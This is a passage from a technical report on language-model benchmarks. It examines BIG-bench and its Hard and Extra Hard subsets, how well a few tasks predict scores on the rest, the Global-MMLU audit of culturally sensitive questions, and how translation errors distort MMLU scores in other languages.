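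| Task | 7.1 billion parameters | Gopher (280 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| General Knowledge | 53.0% | 93.9% |
| Hindu Knowledge | 37.0% | 80.0% |
| Entailed Polarity (English) | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| English Proverbs | 39.4% | 57.6% |
| Formal Fallacies | 51.1% | 50.7% |
| Temporal Sequences | 25.4% | 19.0% |

Increasing model size helped most with factual knowledge and not at all with the two logic tasks in the last rows. Similarly, GPT-3 had done better on MMLU's factual subjects than on its mathematical ones. The Hindu Knowledge figures are consistent with a set of 165 questions, which gives a margin of error of about six points, so the gain is far too large to be chance. Gopher scored 57.0% without solved examples and 23 points higher with five. Five examples can't have added much knowledge of Hinduism, so they probably helped by showing what kind of answer to give.

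Gopher's 80% mainly shows how much its English-language training text contains about Hinduism. It is not evidence that Gopher knew Hindi or any other Indian language, because the questions are in English apart from quoted names and phrases. The chant is in Sanskrit, but the question spells it in the Latin alphabet, and a model can complete a famous line that it has often seen in English books and web pages without understanding the words.

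Ability in a language also doesn't guarantee knowledge of a culture associated with it. A model could write fluent Hindi and still know little about Hindu ritual, and many Hindi speakers are not Hindus. Adding questions about India, Nigeria or Peru to an English test makes it less American and fairer as a measure of knowledge, but it doesn't increase the number of languages tested.

### BIG-bench Lite and BIG-bench Hard

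Running a model on all 204 tasks takes a lot of computing, so most developers have used a subset. BIG-bench's organisers provided one, the 24-task BIG-bench Lite, and described it as representative of the whole. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) could find no account of how the organisers had chosen those tasks.

BIG-bench Hard, or BBH, became much more popular. Suzgun and colleagues put it together later in 2022 to isolate the tasks on which models still trailed people. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, list the rules. Suzgun and colleagues excluded a task if

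1. it had more than three subtasks;
2. it had fewer than 103 examples;
3. it had no scores from human raters;
4. its scoring used something other than multiple choice or an exact match with the right answer;
5. the best model's reported score was higher than the average human rater's.

These rules left 23 tasks. Although none of the rules is about language, several would tend to exclude tasks in other languages. A sentence has many good translations, so exact match is a bad way to score translation. A task that covers a dozen languages may well have more than three subtasks. A human score for Kannada riddles requires raters who read Kannada.

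Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, name all 23 tasks, which fall roughly into three groups:

- **Logic and procedures (12):** Boolean Expressions, Dyck Languages, Formal Fallacies, Geometric Shapes, Logical Deduction, Multi-step Arithmetic, Navigate, Object Counting, Shuffled Objects, Temporal Sequences, Web of Lies, Word Sorting.
- **Everyday knowledge and short descriptions (6):** Causal Judgement, Colored Objects, Date Understanding, Movie Recommendation, Penguins in a Table, Sports Understanding.
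- **Wording and humour (5):** Disambiguation QA, Hyperbaton, Ruin Names, Salient Translation Errors, Snarks.

Only one of the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, Salient Translation Errors, involves a human language other than English. It gives the model a German sentence with a faulty English translation and asks it to classify the main error, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Big-Bench Hard*. The task doesn't require writing German, which is also a high-resource language. A model limited to English could still get full marks on the other 22 tasks.

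Some tasks test English itself. Hyperbaton tests the order of adjectives, such as whether "a small red car" sounds better than "a red small car". Disambiguation QA requires working out whom an English pronoun refers to. BBH has served as a standard test of general reasoning, but it partly measures knowledge of English.

It is also unclear how well a BBH score measures reasoning. Suzgun and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples show the steps as well as the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same method on all 23 tasks, but with examples that had nonsensical steps and correct final answers. One example included the step that English does not permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" means "not True".

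Codex, an OpenAI model, did best on average when the worked examples had valid steps. It did nearly as well when the steps were invalid, and worse when the examples gave only the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in the original worked examples for three tasks. One example changed −41 to −61 halfway through a multiplication and still ended with the right product, 123. The experiment covered only one model, so the result may not hold for others, but it suggests that much of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting came from something other than sound logic in the examples.

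### How far a few tasks predict the rest

If scores on different tasks rise and fall together, a developer can test a model on a few tasks and predict its scores on the others. Ye and colleagues investigated this with 56,143 past results from BIG-bench. They excluded programmatic tasks, subtasks with fewer than 100 examples and subtasks on which every model scored zero. The remaining results covered 51 models from six families and 313 subtasks.

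Each result is a combination of model family, number of parameters, subtask and number of solved examples, together with the score, which runs from 0 to 1. Ye and colleagues trained several kinds of predictor on most of the results and had them predict the rest. They measured success mainly by R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(predicted − actual)² / Σ(mean − actual)²

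An R² of 1 means every prediction is exactly right, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the mean. Even a very simple formula, which adjusted the overall average for how good the model generally was and how easy the subtask generally was, reached 0.71. The two best predictors, one of them a small neural network, reached just over 0.95, with a typical error of about five percentage points.

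That figure is for the easiest version of the problem. If the predictor has already seen how a model did on a subtask with one solved example and with three, its score with two is not hard to predict. When Ye and colleagues held back the results of whole model families on whole groups of subtasks, R² fell to 0.86, so past results were still a good guide to models of a familiar size. When they predicted the scores of PaLM's largest version, with about 540 billion parameters, from smaller models, R² was only 0.15, which makes past results a very poor guide to a much larger model.

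They then looked for the smallest set of subtasks that would predict a new model family's scores on the rest. The best of 5,000 random sets of eight subtasks predicted them as well as BBH, which counts as 24 subtasks in their data. Random sets of sixteen matched BBH without any searching. In one case, predictions from BBH wrongly ranked a 2-billion-parameter Google model above GPT-3 Large, which won twice as often as it lost on the full set of subtasks.

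This is a reason to drop the habit of treating a BBH score as a summary of BIG-bench. It is not quite a criticism of BBH, because Suzgun and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for models, and hard tasks need not be typical.

The same caution applies to languages. The eight subtasks that matched BBH, which include four-digit multiplication, following a chess game, physics and English past tenses, are all in English. They predict the remaining subtasks well on average, but most of those are in English too. A predictor could be badly wrong about Kannada and Hindi and still have a high R², because those languages account for so few of the results. Removing subtasks on which every model scored zero could also hide the languages that models handled worst.

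Another search method added one subtask at a time, always taking the one that improved the predictions most. Its list begins with a Czech task about restaurants, which might mean that performance in a second language is unusually informative about a model. But Ye and colleagues found this method unstable, so the Czech task's position may be an accident.

Model size is one reason scores are so predictable. Kearns took BBH scores from Hugging Face's public ranking and applied factor analysis, which psychologists use to find a few underlying traits behind many test results. Kearns found one dominant factor and concluded that it mostly reflected the number of parameters. Larger models did better on nearly everything, but this does not show that the tasks all measure one general ability.

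### BIG-bench Extra Hard

By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BBH, and developers had stopped reporting BBH results for new models. Kazemi and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, identified several weaknesses besides the high scores. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers and another five had at most five, so guessing earned a lot of points. The questions were short, averaging about 700 characters. Some tasks also had shortcuts. In Geometric Shapes, where the model has to identify a shape from drawing commands, the answer was a triangle whenever exactly three of the commands drew a line.

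Kazemi and colleagues replaced each task with a harder one that tests a similar skill. The new benchmark, BIG-bench Extra Hard (BBEH), has 200 questions in every task but one, which has 120, for a total of 4,520. They kept revising each task until two of Google's own models both scored below 70%. Making the formulas in Boolean Expressions longer did not make that task harder, because one of the models treated them as computer code, so they replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa".

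Language coverage hardly changed. The new version of Hyperbaton uses an invented variety of English with a different order of adjectives. Linguini replaces the German translation task and asks the model to work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples and apply them. It is a good test of finding patterns, and a difficult one, with a best score of 19.5%. But solving such a puzzle shows that a model can learn from the examples it is given, not that it can answer a question in Yoruba.

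Kazemi and colleagues also switched to combining the scores with the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores. They did this because an ordinary average can hide a complete failure on one task behind good results on others. If a model scores 80%, 80% and 5% on three tasks, its ordinary average is 55%, but its harmonic mean is about 13%.

arithmetic mean = (80 + 80 + 5) / 3 = 55

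harmonic mean = 3 / (1/80 + 1/80 + 1/5) = 3 / 0.225 ≈ 13.3

The weakest task dominates the harmonic mean. If the model improves from 80% to 90% on one of its good tasks, the harmonic mean rises only from 13.3 to 13.4, but if it improves from 5% to 15% on its bad one, the harmonic mean rises to 32.7. The arithmetic mean rises by 3.3 points in both cases.

The harmonic mean divides by each score, so a single score of zero would make it undefined. Kazemi and colleagues therefore added one percentage point to every score before averaging. In the example, this raises the result from 13.3 to 15.7.

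The choice of average changes the ranking of the models. In the table, the first column is the average over all the questions pooled together, and the second is the adjusted harmonic mean over the 23 tasks.

| Model | All questions pooled | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.9% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | about 35% | 6.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 54.2% | 44.8% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the best of the general-purpose models, and OpenAI's o3-mini was the best of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, got far more questions right than Gemini but had a lower harmonic mean because it scored zero on two tasks. If it had scored 20% on each, its harmonic mean would have been nearly 16%.

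Kazemi and colleagues found that scores below chance mostly came from models that hit the limit on reply length before reaching an answer. A very low harmonic mean can therefore reflect that limit as much as a lack of ability. The measure is strict, and developers should publish the individual task scores alongside it.

A harmonic mean would suit multilingual tests for the same reason it suits BBEH. If a model scored 80% in English, 80% in German and 5% in Yoruba, its average would be 55%, which is far from its score in any of the three languages. Its harmonic mean would be about 13%, low enough for a Yoruba speaker to suspect that the model might do badly in their language.

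The gap between o3-mini and the general-purpose models also varied widely by task. On Object Counting, o3-mini scored 90.0% and GPT-4o scored 6.5%. On Linguini, the scores were 17.0% and 15.5%. On recognising sarcasm, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, scoring 24.0% against 38.5%. Long reasoning helped most with counting, arithmetic and planning, and least with humour, common sense and judgements about causes.

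All these results are from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. BBEH also does not test a model's ability in languages such as Hindi or Yoruba.

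## Audits of the questions: how much of MMLU assumes Western knowledge

A question can come from an American exam without requiring knowledge of the United States. Gema and colleagues traced most of MMLU's High School Biology questions to practice material for Advanced Placement exams, but biology is the same in every country. Finding out how much of MMLU depends on a particular place or culture therefore requires reading the questions one by one. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) recruited 200 people to read a sample, and found that 28% of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The share in the full test is probably higher, between 32% and 39%, because the sample underrepresented subjects such as law.

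### How the reviewers labelled the questions

Singh and colleagues drew 50 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, or about a fifth of the test. Paid and volunteer reviewers read them in English and decided whether a correct answer required any of these:

- **Cultural knowledge:** the beliefs, values, customs or art of a particular group.
- **Regional knowledge:** facts tied to a particular part of the world, such as its landmarks or environment.
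- **Dialect knowledge:** slang, idioms and other expressions from a regional variety of English.

Reviewers who chose culture or region then picked the specific one from a menu. At least three people read every question, and more than three read 96.4% of them. A tag counted if at least half of a question's reviewers applied it. Questions with at least one counted tag are classed as culturally sensitive, and the rest as culturally agnostic.

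The paper calls this a majority vote, but a tie is enough for a question to count as sensitive. Ties must have been common, since Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found a median of four reviewers per question among the 400 they reused in *Gold vs. Translation*.

One of the sensitive questions comes from US Foreign Policy. It is slightly reworded here.

How did the expansion of the United States after 1865 differ from its expansion before?

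- A. It aimed at territory instead of markets.
- B. It aimed at markets instead of territory.
- C. It took place only in Latin America.
- D. There was none after 1865.

The answer is B, and working it out requires some knowledge of American history. An agnostic question from High School Statistics, also reworded, describes a factory that makes ball bearings 1.25 centimetres wide. Each morning the staff measure the first 30 and stop the machine if the average is off by more than 0.02 centimetres. Test-takers must say what a Type II error, which means missing a real fault, would lead to.

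- A. A justified halt.
- B. A needless halt.
- C. More bearings of the wrong size.
- D. More bearings of the right size.

The answer is C in any country.

Other cases are less clear. One sensitive question in Prehistory asks for the name of an Arctic stone-tool tradition, which an archaeologist anywhere might have studied. All 50 questions sampled from World Religions are sensitive, although that subject is one of the less American parts of MMLU. A question is labeled sensitive if it depends on knowing about a particular group or place, which doesn't make it a bad question. Thellmann and colleagues used a similar definition and classed 95.4% of the questions from Denmark's citizenship and residence exams as sensitive, as expected for a test about Denmark. Sensitive questions are a problem in MMLU because people use it as a general test and most of these questions are about one country.

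### What each percentage refers to

The study's percentages have several different denominators, which makes them easy to misquote.

| Finding | Out of |
|---|---|
| 28% are culturally sensitive | All 2,850 sampled questions |
| 54.7% need regional knowledge only, 32.7% cultural only, 10.6% both, 1.5% all three kinds, 0.5% dialect only | The 792 sensitive questions |
| 86.5% concern Western culture | Sensitive questions with exactly one culture tag |
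| 64.5% concern North America, 20.4% Europe | Sensitive questions with exactly one region tag |
| 73.9% concern the United States, 8% the United Kingdom | Western-culture questions with exactly one country tag |
| 89.6% concern the United States | North American questions with exactly one country tag |
| 68% are sensitive | The 650 sampled humanities questions |
| 2.4% are sensitive | The 950 sampled STEM questions |

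So it would be wrong to write that 86.5% of MMLU is about Western culture. Singh and colleagues make a smaller mistake of this kind in their list of contributions, which says that 28% of the questions require knowledge of Western cultures. The 28% also includes a small number of questions about places such as India, Iraq and Japan. South Asia accounts for 4.0% of the culture tags, East Asia for 3.1%, the Middle East for 2.7%, Latin America for 1.3% and Africa for 1.1%.

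The paper also gives two counts of sensitive STEM questions out of 950, 30 (about 3%) in its text and 23 (2.4%) in its table. The table must be right, because only 23 brings the total to 792.

### From the sample to the real test

Sampling 50 questions from every subject works well for comparing subjects, but it misrepresents the test as a whole. Professional Law, International Law and Jurisprudence supplied 150 of the 2,850 sampled questions (5.3%). *The WoW* (2026), which sorted MMLU's subjects into disciplines, reports that the three subjects have 1,763 questions (12.6%) in the released test.

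One can reweight the sample by applying each category's sensitive rate to its number of questions in the released test, using the subject counts in Alzahrani and colleagues. The table follows Singh and colleagues in splitting MMLU's "Other" group into medicine, business and general knowledge.

| Category | Sampled | Sensitive | Rate | Released test | Estimated sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
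| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68.0% | 4,705 | 3,199 |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 34.7% | 3,077 | 1,067 |
| STEM | 950 | 23 | 2.4% | 3,153 | 76 |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5.4% | 1,505 | 82 |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18.0% | 719 | 129 |
| General knowledge | 100 | 64 | 64.0% | 883 | 565 |
| All | 2,850 | 792 | 27.8% | 14,042 | about 5,120 |

5,120 / 14,042 ≈ 36.5%

This figure was calculated for this report and does not come from Singh and colleagues. Nearly all of the increase comes from the humanities, which make up 22.8% of the sample and 33.5% of the released test.

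The estimate applies the same rate of sensitive questions to every subject in a category, although the rates differ. Reviewers marked every sampled question as sensitive in two subjects, Moral Scenarios and World Religions, and none in twelve others, such as Formal Logic and Econometrics. Setting those fourteen subjects to 100% or 0% raises the estimate to about 39%.

A good part of that share comes from a single phrase in the instructions for Moral Scenarios, which has 895 questions in the released test. Singh and colleagues explain that the subject counts as sensitive because its instructions refer to "moral standards in the US". If most of the stories would be judged the same way in other countries, the subject belongs with the agnostic questions, and the share for the whole test falls to about 32%. The total also moves by about one percentage point for every ten by which the true rate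 for Professional Law differs from the average used here.

### Why models score higher on the sensitive questions

Singh and colleagues then tested 14 models from 2024 in 42 languages, giving each model five solved examples. The models did better on the sensitive questions, which one would expect to be harder.

| Models | Agnostic | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Small (7 to 12 billion parameters) | 51.3% | 54.8% |
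| Mid-size (27 to 34 billion) | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| Large (70 billion or more) | 61.6% | 66.8% |

The reason is the mix of subjects. STEM makes up 45.0% of the agnostic questions and 2.9% of the sensitive ones, while the humanities make up 10.1% and 55.8%. Models of that period were weaker in STEM. Aya Expanse 32B, for instance, averaged 66.4% across all subjects but scored lower in most STEM subjects.

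An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model scores 80% on agnostic history questions and 75% on sensitive ones, and 50% on agnostic mathematics questions and 45% on sensitive ones. Sensitive questions are five points harder in both subjects. But if the agnostic set is four fifths mathematics and the sensitive set is nine tenths history, the model scores 56% on the agnostic set and 72% on the sensitive set, so the sensitive questions appear easier overall.

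agnostic: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56

sensitive: 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 75 = 72

For a fairer comparison, Singh and colleagues built Global-MMLU Lite, which has 200 sensitive and 200 agnostic questions in each of 15 languages. They left out the fourteen subjects in which all or none of the sampled questions were sensitive, and took the same number of each kind from every remaining subject, usually five. On this set the models did worse on the sensitive questions, as one would expect.

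*The Art of Asking* (2025) tested five versions of a model, each trained on a different kind of synthetic data, on 200 sensitive and 200 other questions in English, German and Spanish. All five versions also scored lower on the sensitive questions, by 3.0 to 7.2 points. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they answered the same questions and a score on 200 questions has a margin of error of nearly seven points. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models that take spoken input and found that their answers to sensitive questions were less stable when the speaker's accent or gender changed, and especially when the order of the options changed.

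Sensitive questions are probably somewhat harder for models than agnostic questions in the same subject. The raw scores on the two full subsets do not show this difference, and they are not directly comparable.

### Do the rankings change?

For each language, Singh and colleagues ranked the 14 models on all 2,850 questions, ranked them again on each subset, and counted how many models changed rank. On average, 3.4 models changed rank on the agnostic questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones. They concluded that translated MMLU distorts rankings and recommended that developers report scores on the two subsets separately.

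Most changes in rank were small. In the conference version of the paper, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) report average ranking shifts of 3.7 positions on agnostic questions and 7.3 on sensitive ones. These figures are totals for all 14 models, not per model, so the average model moved about half a place even on the sensitive questions. Neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved more than one place. Qwen2.5 32B moved the most, falling five places in Malagasy.

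The average number of models that changed rank also varies with how much digital text a language has. These averages come from the paper's per-language tables because its main text gives a different figure for low-resource languages.

| Languages | Agnostic | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource (19) | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Mid-resource (10) | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Low-resource (13) | 3.2 | 5.7 |

The sensitive questions therefore changed the order of the models most in languages such as Chinese and Hindi, which the study classes as high-resource.

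The unequal sizes of the two groups skew this comparison. The agnostic questions are 72% of the sample (2,058 questions), so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the ranking based on the whole. The sensitive questions are only 28% (792 questions), and a random group of that size would also have produced more changes than the remaining questions. The right comparison would be between the sensitive questions and random groups of 792 questions.

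Global-MMLU Lite avoids the problem because its two halves are the same size. The paper's table for Lite covers seven open models, and a count of its entries gives an average of 2.9 models changing rank on the agnostic half and 2.2 on the sensitive half, so the difference reverses slightly. Singh and colleagues describe the sensitive half of Lite as more volatile, which is true of how much a model's accuracy varies between languages but not of the rankings.

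Thellmann and colleagues also found little change in rankings when they ran 29 models on translations of MMLU into Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They describe the rankings on sensitive and agnostic questions as highly stable. The evidence that American content changes how models rank is therefore weak, at least for these sets of models. There is good evidence that much of the content is American, which matters to anyone who reads the scores as a measure of what a model knows about the rest of the world.

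Rankings can still reverse between two particular models, and it helps to see how. Suppose model A scores 80% on agnostic questions and 70% on sensitive ones, while model B scores 76% and 84%. With 72% agnostic and 28% sensitive questions, the overall scores are:

A: 0.72 × 80 + 0.28 × 70 = 77.2

B: 0.72 × 76 + 0.28 × 84 ≈ 78.2

B scores higher overall, although A is better on the questions that don't depend on place or culture. If s is the share of sensitive questions, A scores 80 − 10s and B scores 76 + 8s, so B leads when s is above 4/18, or about 22%. At the reweighted share of 36.5%, B's lead grows from 1.0 points to 2.6. Someone who wants a mathematics tutor in Hindi should probably choose A, but couldn't tell that from the overall score.

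### Uneven scores in low-resource languages

Accuracy was lowest in low-resource languages, and it varied most between languages in that group. Singh and colleagues measured this variation by taking the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the languages in a group and averaging it over the models.

| Languages | Agnostic | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 3.21 points | 3.86 points |
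| Mid-resource | 3.42 points | 4.60 points |
| Low-resource | 6.37 points | 6.78 points |

The spread roughly doubles from high- to low-resource languages on both culturally agnostic and culturally sensitive questions, but it is only about half a point to a point wider on the sensitive ones. Language therefore accounts for far more of the spread than culture does. Exposure also varies among low-resource languages, since a model may have seen a fair amount of Swahili and almost no Nyanja.

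Newer models score more evenly across languages, at least in those with plenty of text. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) gave ten frontier models 500 Global-MMLU questions, half of them culturally sensitive, in ten languages. Mean accuracy was 89.2% in English, 87.7% in Spanish, 84.9% in Hindi and 84.7% in Arabic. But its published averages include no low-resource languages, where the large gaps were in 2024.

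### How reliable the labels are

The reviewers judged the English text, and Singh and colleagues then applied the same labels to each question in 41 other languages. The labels therefore can't identify cultural problems created by translation. They also stay the same regardless of who is answering. A question about Hindu ritual is labeled "sensitive" in both Hindi and Lithuanian, though it tests local knowledge in Hindi and foreign knowledge in Lithuanian.

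Reviewers disagreed most about Moral Scenarios, and High School US History was also among the six subjects with notable disagreement. The result for Moral Scenarios seems odd, because every question sampled from it was classed as sensitive. The tie rule may explain this, because a question on which reviewers split evenly counts as sensitive. Another possible reason is that Singh and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does. Such measures can be low when nearly every answer is the same, because chance agreement is then very high. This happened with Thellmann and colleagues' Danish questions, where all three reviewers agreed on 84% of the questions but Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic, was only 0.25.

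AI models are not yet a good substitute for human reviewers. Thellmann and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 217 questions from Global-MMLU Lite, and its labels matched the human ones on 73.3% of them. It recognised 84.5% of the culturally agnostic questions but only 61.7% of the culturally sensitive ones. While the researchers were refining its instructions, it tended to miss Western philosophical terms and questions that implicitly assume an American setting. Its labels matched the human ones on 90.6% of questions from Nordic and Baltic tests, where the local content is more obvious.

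Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a far lower figure in *MuBench*. They translated several English tests into 61 languages and had GPT-4o flag any translated question that conflicted with the culture of the new language or whose right answer might change there. It flagged 2.1% of the MMLU translations. Part of the difference from 28% may come from questions GPT-4o overlooked, but most of it comes from the definition. The 2.1% is an estimate of how many questions go wrong when they move to another culture, whereas the 28% includes questions that still work but depend on knowledge of a particular culture. For example, the question about American expansion after 1865 requires American history, but GPT-4o had no reason to flag it because the right answer is the same in Hindi.

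By the narrower definition, cultural problems are more common in MMLU than in MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4o flagged 0.7% of the translations, and less common than in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, where it flagged 6.3%. GPT-4o flagged none of the science questions in GPQA.

### Similar problems in other tests

Translators working on *Uhura* (2024), a benchmark in low-resource African languages, found that some TruthfulQA questions tested knowledge of the United States and Britain even in translation. One question asks what happens if you fly the US flag at night, and another asks what the British slang word "chav" originally stood for. The translators also objected to some questions for repeating stereotypes about Africa.

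Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, examined all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual answers, and found that only 362 (8.4%) concern the Global South. Colombia accounts for 128 of the 362, and 117 of those ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. Zahra and colleagues traced these 117 to a single contributor. Without Colombia, the Global South has 234 questions, or 5.4% of the test. These counts are more dependable than some of the paper's other results, which rest on a scoring scheme that two raters applied very differently. Their agreement on whether a question leaves out the Global South or describes it in colonial terms was worse than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.40.

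## Translation studies: what happens to MMLU's questions outside English

A translated MMLU still contains questions that depend on knowledge of the United States, and translation can also damage questions that were sound in English. Both problems make a model lose points for reasons unrelated to its ability in the language. Less often, translation makes a question easier and inflates the model's score.

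### Four translations of the same test

Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) produced the first widely used translation in *Okapi*, to test open models they were training to follow instructions in 26 languages. They had ChatGPT translate 13,062 MMLU questions into each language. Their prompt asked for text that would sound natural to native speakers and terminology exact enough for experts, a demanding standard for the 2023 version of ChatGPT in languages such as Kannada or Nepali.

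In 2024, OpenAI hired professional translators to translate MMLU's 14,042 questions into 14 languages, including Yoruba and Swahili. The resulting dataset, MMMLU, contains nearly 197,000 translated questions.

For Global-MMLU, Singh and colleagues combined machine and human translation. They ran the whole test through Google Translate into 41 languages. They chose Google Translate partly because language models tend to favour their own wording, so a test translated by ChatGPT might give ChatGPT an advantage. They then paid professionals to correct the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions, recruited volunteers for eleven more languages, and took ten others from MMMLU. The remaining sixteen versions are uncorrected machine translations.

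The editors made 7,565 changes, to 36.9% of the questions they reviewed. Some edits only made a sentence more fluent, so 36.9% is not an error rate. The test has about 211,000 questions across the fifteen edited languages, of which the editors reviewed roughly a tenth and changed 3.6%.

In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024), Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues translated MMLU and four other tests into 20 European languages using DeepL, a commercial translation service. They called the collection EU20.

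| Version | Translator | Languages | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okapi | ChatGPT | 26 | None documented |
| MMMLU | Professional translators | 14 | People translated every question |
| Global-MMLU | Google Translate, with MMMLU for ten languages | 41 | Partial in 15 languages, none in 16 |
| EU20 | DeepL | 20 | None documented at release |

A "multilingual MMLU score" can come from any of these, and papers don't always make clear which one they used.

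### How a question breaks

Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024), in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, collected examples of translation errors from questions that GPT-4 answered correctly in English but wrongly in Spanish. One question asks which English landscape painter used tiny touches of local colour. The answer is John Constable, but Microsoft's Azure Translator rendered his name as "Juan Alguacil" (*alguacil* is a Spanish word for a constable) and left the other three painters' names unchanged. GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds. Elsewhere, Stephen King became "Esteban Rey".

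Technical terms are mistranslated in the same way. A lieutenant general is a *teniente general* in Spanish, but the translation had "general de teniente", which is not a rank. Errors in small words matter too, as when "older" became "old".

Some MMLU questions have no good translation. One in US Foreign Policy asks what people meant by the "American multiplication table", a phrase for the rapid growth of the country's population. Azure Translator and ChatGPT both translated it into Spanish word for word, and GPT-4 misinterpreted it as growing international influence. A better translator would not have helped, because Spanish has no equivalent phrase.

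Questions about American law raise a related difficulty. A contract question may depend on "consideration", the thing of value that each side must give for a promise to be binding. Spanish contract law has no such requirement, and the everyday word *consideración* means respect or thoughtfulness. A translator can find a technical phrase for the legal term, but a Spanish lawyer would still be answering a question about American law.

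Translation software also sometimes leaves an option blank or in English. A blank makes the question almost impossible if it replaces the right answer, and easier if it replaces a wrong one. In 2024 Thellmann and colleagues estimated that this affected at most 2.1% of MMLU questions in any of their languages, with Portuguese the worst.

### What ruined questions cost

Suppose translation damages some questions so badly that a model can only guess at them. Let *r* be the share of damaged questions, *a* the model's accuracy on the rest, and *c* the accuracy expected from guessing.

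score = (1 − r) × a + r × c

If a model can answer 88% of sound questions and the translation ruins 10% of the test, then

score = 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 25 = 79.2 + 2.5 = 81.7

The model appears to be more than six points worse in the second language, although its ability is the same in both. The translation may lower the score even further. The Constable question led GPT-4 to a wrong answer, and if every ruined question did that, the score would be 79.2%.

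If translation errors ruin a share r of the questions, so that a model can only guess at them, its score falls by r × (a − c), where a is its accuracy on sound questions and c is the 25% expected from guessing. The best models lose the most. With 10% of questions ruined, a model at 88% loses 6.3 points and a model at 40% loses 1.5. BLOOM 7B, one of the base models that Lai and colleagues tested, averaged 27.1% on their translated MMLU, so it would have lost only about 0.2 points. Translation errors therefore had little effect on the scores of the small open models of 2023, but they have a much larger effect now that models are more accurate.

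Translation quality also varies by language. If translation ruins 2% of the questions in German and 10% in Latvian, the same model scores 86.7% in German and 81.7% in Latvian, and a reader would naturally conclude that it knows less Latvian.

### Repairing the Spanish questions

Plaza and colleagues tried to measure the loss for Spanish. They took 1,194 questions from Miscellaneous, Philosophy and US Foreign Policy, translated them with both Azure Translator and ChatGPT, and had GPT-4 answer all three versions. Azure was a pointed choice, since OpenAI had used it to test GPT-4 in other languages. Two experts then examined every question that GPT-4 got right in English and wrong in Spanish, corrected the faulty translations, and ran those questions again. The totals for the three subjects are:

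| | English | Azure | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 93 | 141 | 134 |
| Right in English but wrong in Spanish | | 69 | 57 |
| Of these, with a faulty translation | | 59 | 25 |
| Right after correction | | 34 | 16 |

GPT-4 scored 4.0 points lower on MMLU questions that Azure had translated into Spanish than on the English originals. Correcting the translation would reduce the gap to 1.2 points, so most of the gap seems to have come from the translation.

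That is probably too generous to GPT-4. It also got 21 questions right in Azure's Spanish that it had got wrong in English, which suggests that its answers vary somewhat between versions by chance. It might have answered some of the 34 recovered questions correctly on a second attempt without any correction to the translation. Plaza and colleagues acknowledge this, but they didn't rerun the uncorrected translations, which would have shown how often answers change in this way.

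The results also varied by subject. Correcting Azure's translations recovered 64% of the lost questions in Miscellaneous, which is full of names and titles, and 34% in Philosophy. These translations were into Spanish, one of the easiest languages for translation software. A smaller language would have more translation errors but also more mistakes by the model itself, so translation could account for a larger or smaller share of the gap.

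### An audit of 280,840 translated questions

*Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) checked EU20 automatically, in three stages, because it would be impractical to have two experts read every question in twenty languages.

They first looked for missing text and found an empty question or option in 678 of the 280,840 translated questions in the MMLU test set, or 0.24%. By the formula above, that would lower a strong model's score by about 0.15 points, too little to seriously distort the results. They translated the affected text again.

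They then scored every translation with xCOMET-XXL, which predicts translation quality on a scale from 0 to 1. For MMLU, the median score ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 across languages. Across all five EU20 tests, German, Danish and Swedish scored highest, at 0.87 to 0.88, followed by Dutch at 0.85. Polish, Finnish, Slovenian, Spanish and Romanian scored around 0.82, Greek and Estonian around 0.77, and Latvian lowest, at 0.75.

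Longer questions received lower scores for translation quality. In MMLU, the rank correlation between length and quality was between −0.39 and −0.68, depending on the language. A long question gives the translator more chances to make mistakes, and MMLU's long questions are spread unevenly across subjects. Many questions in Professional Law, the largest subject in the test, describe a whole legal dispute before the actual question, so this subject may also be one of the worst translated.

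In the last stage, three language models marked errors, and an error counted if at least two of them reported it. They found accuracy errors in 150 to 322 of every 1,000 MMLU questions, depending on the language. About 82% of these were major, meaning they damaged the sense. That implies a serious error in roughly 12 to 26% of questions, so the 10% in the calculation above is not unreasonable. But a mistranslated phrase doesn't always prevent a model from finding the answer, and humans didn't check the models' judgements on a large scale. I would use these rates to decide which languages and tests need attention, not to count ruined questions.

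Thellmann and colleagues also compared three translations of the same 2,378 MMLU questions. These are the median xCOMET-XXL scores:

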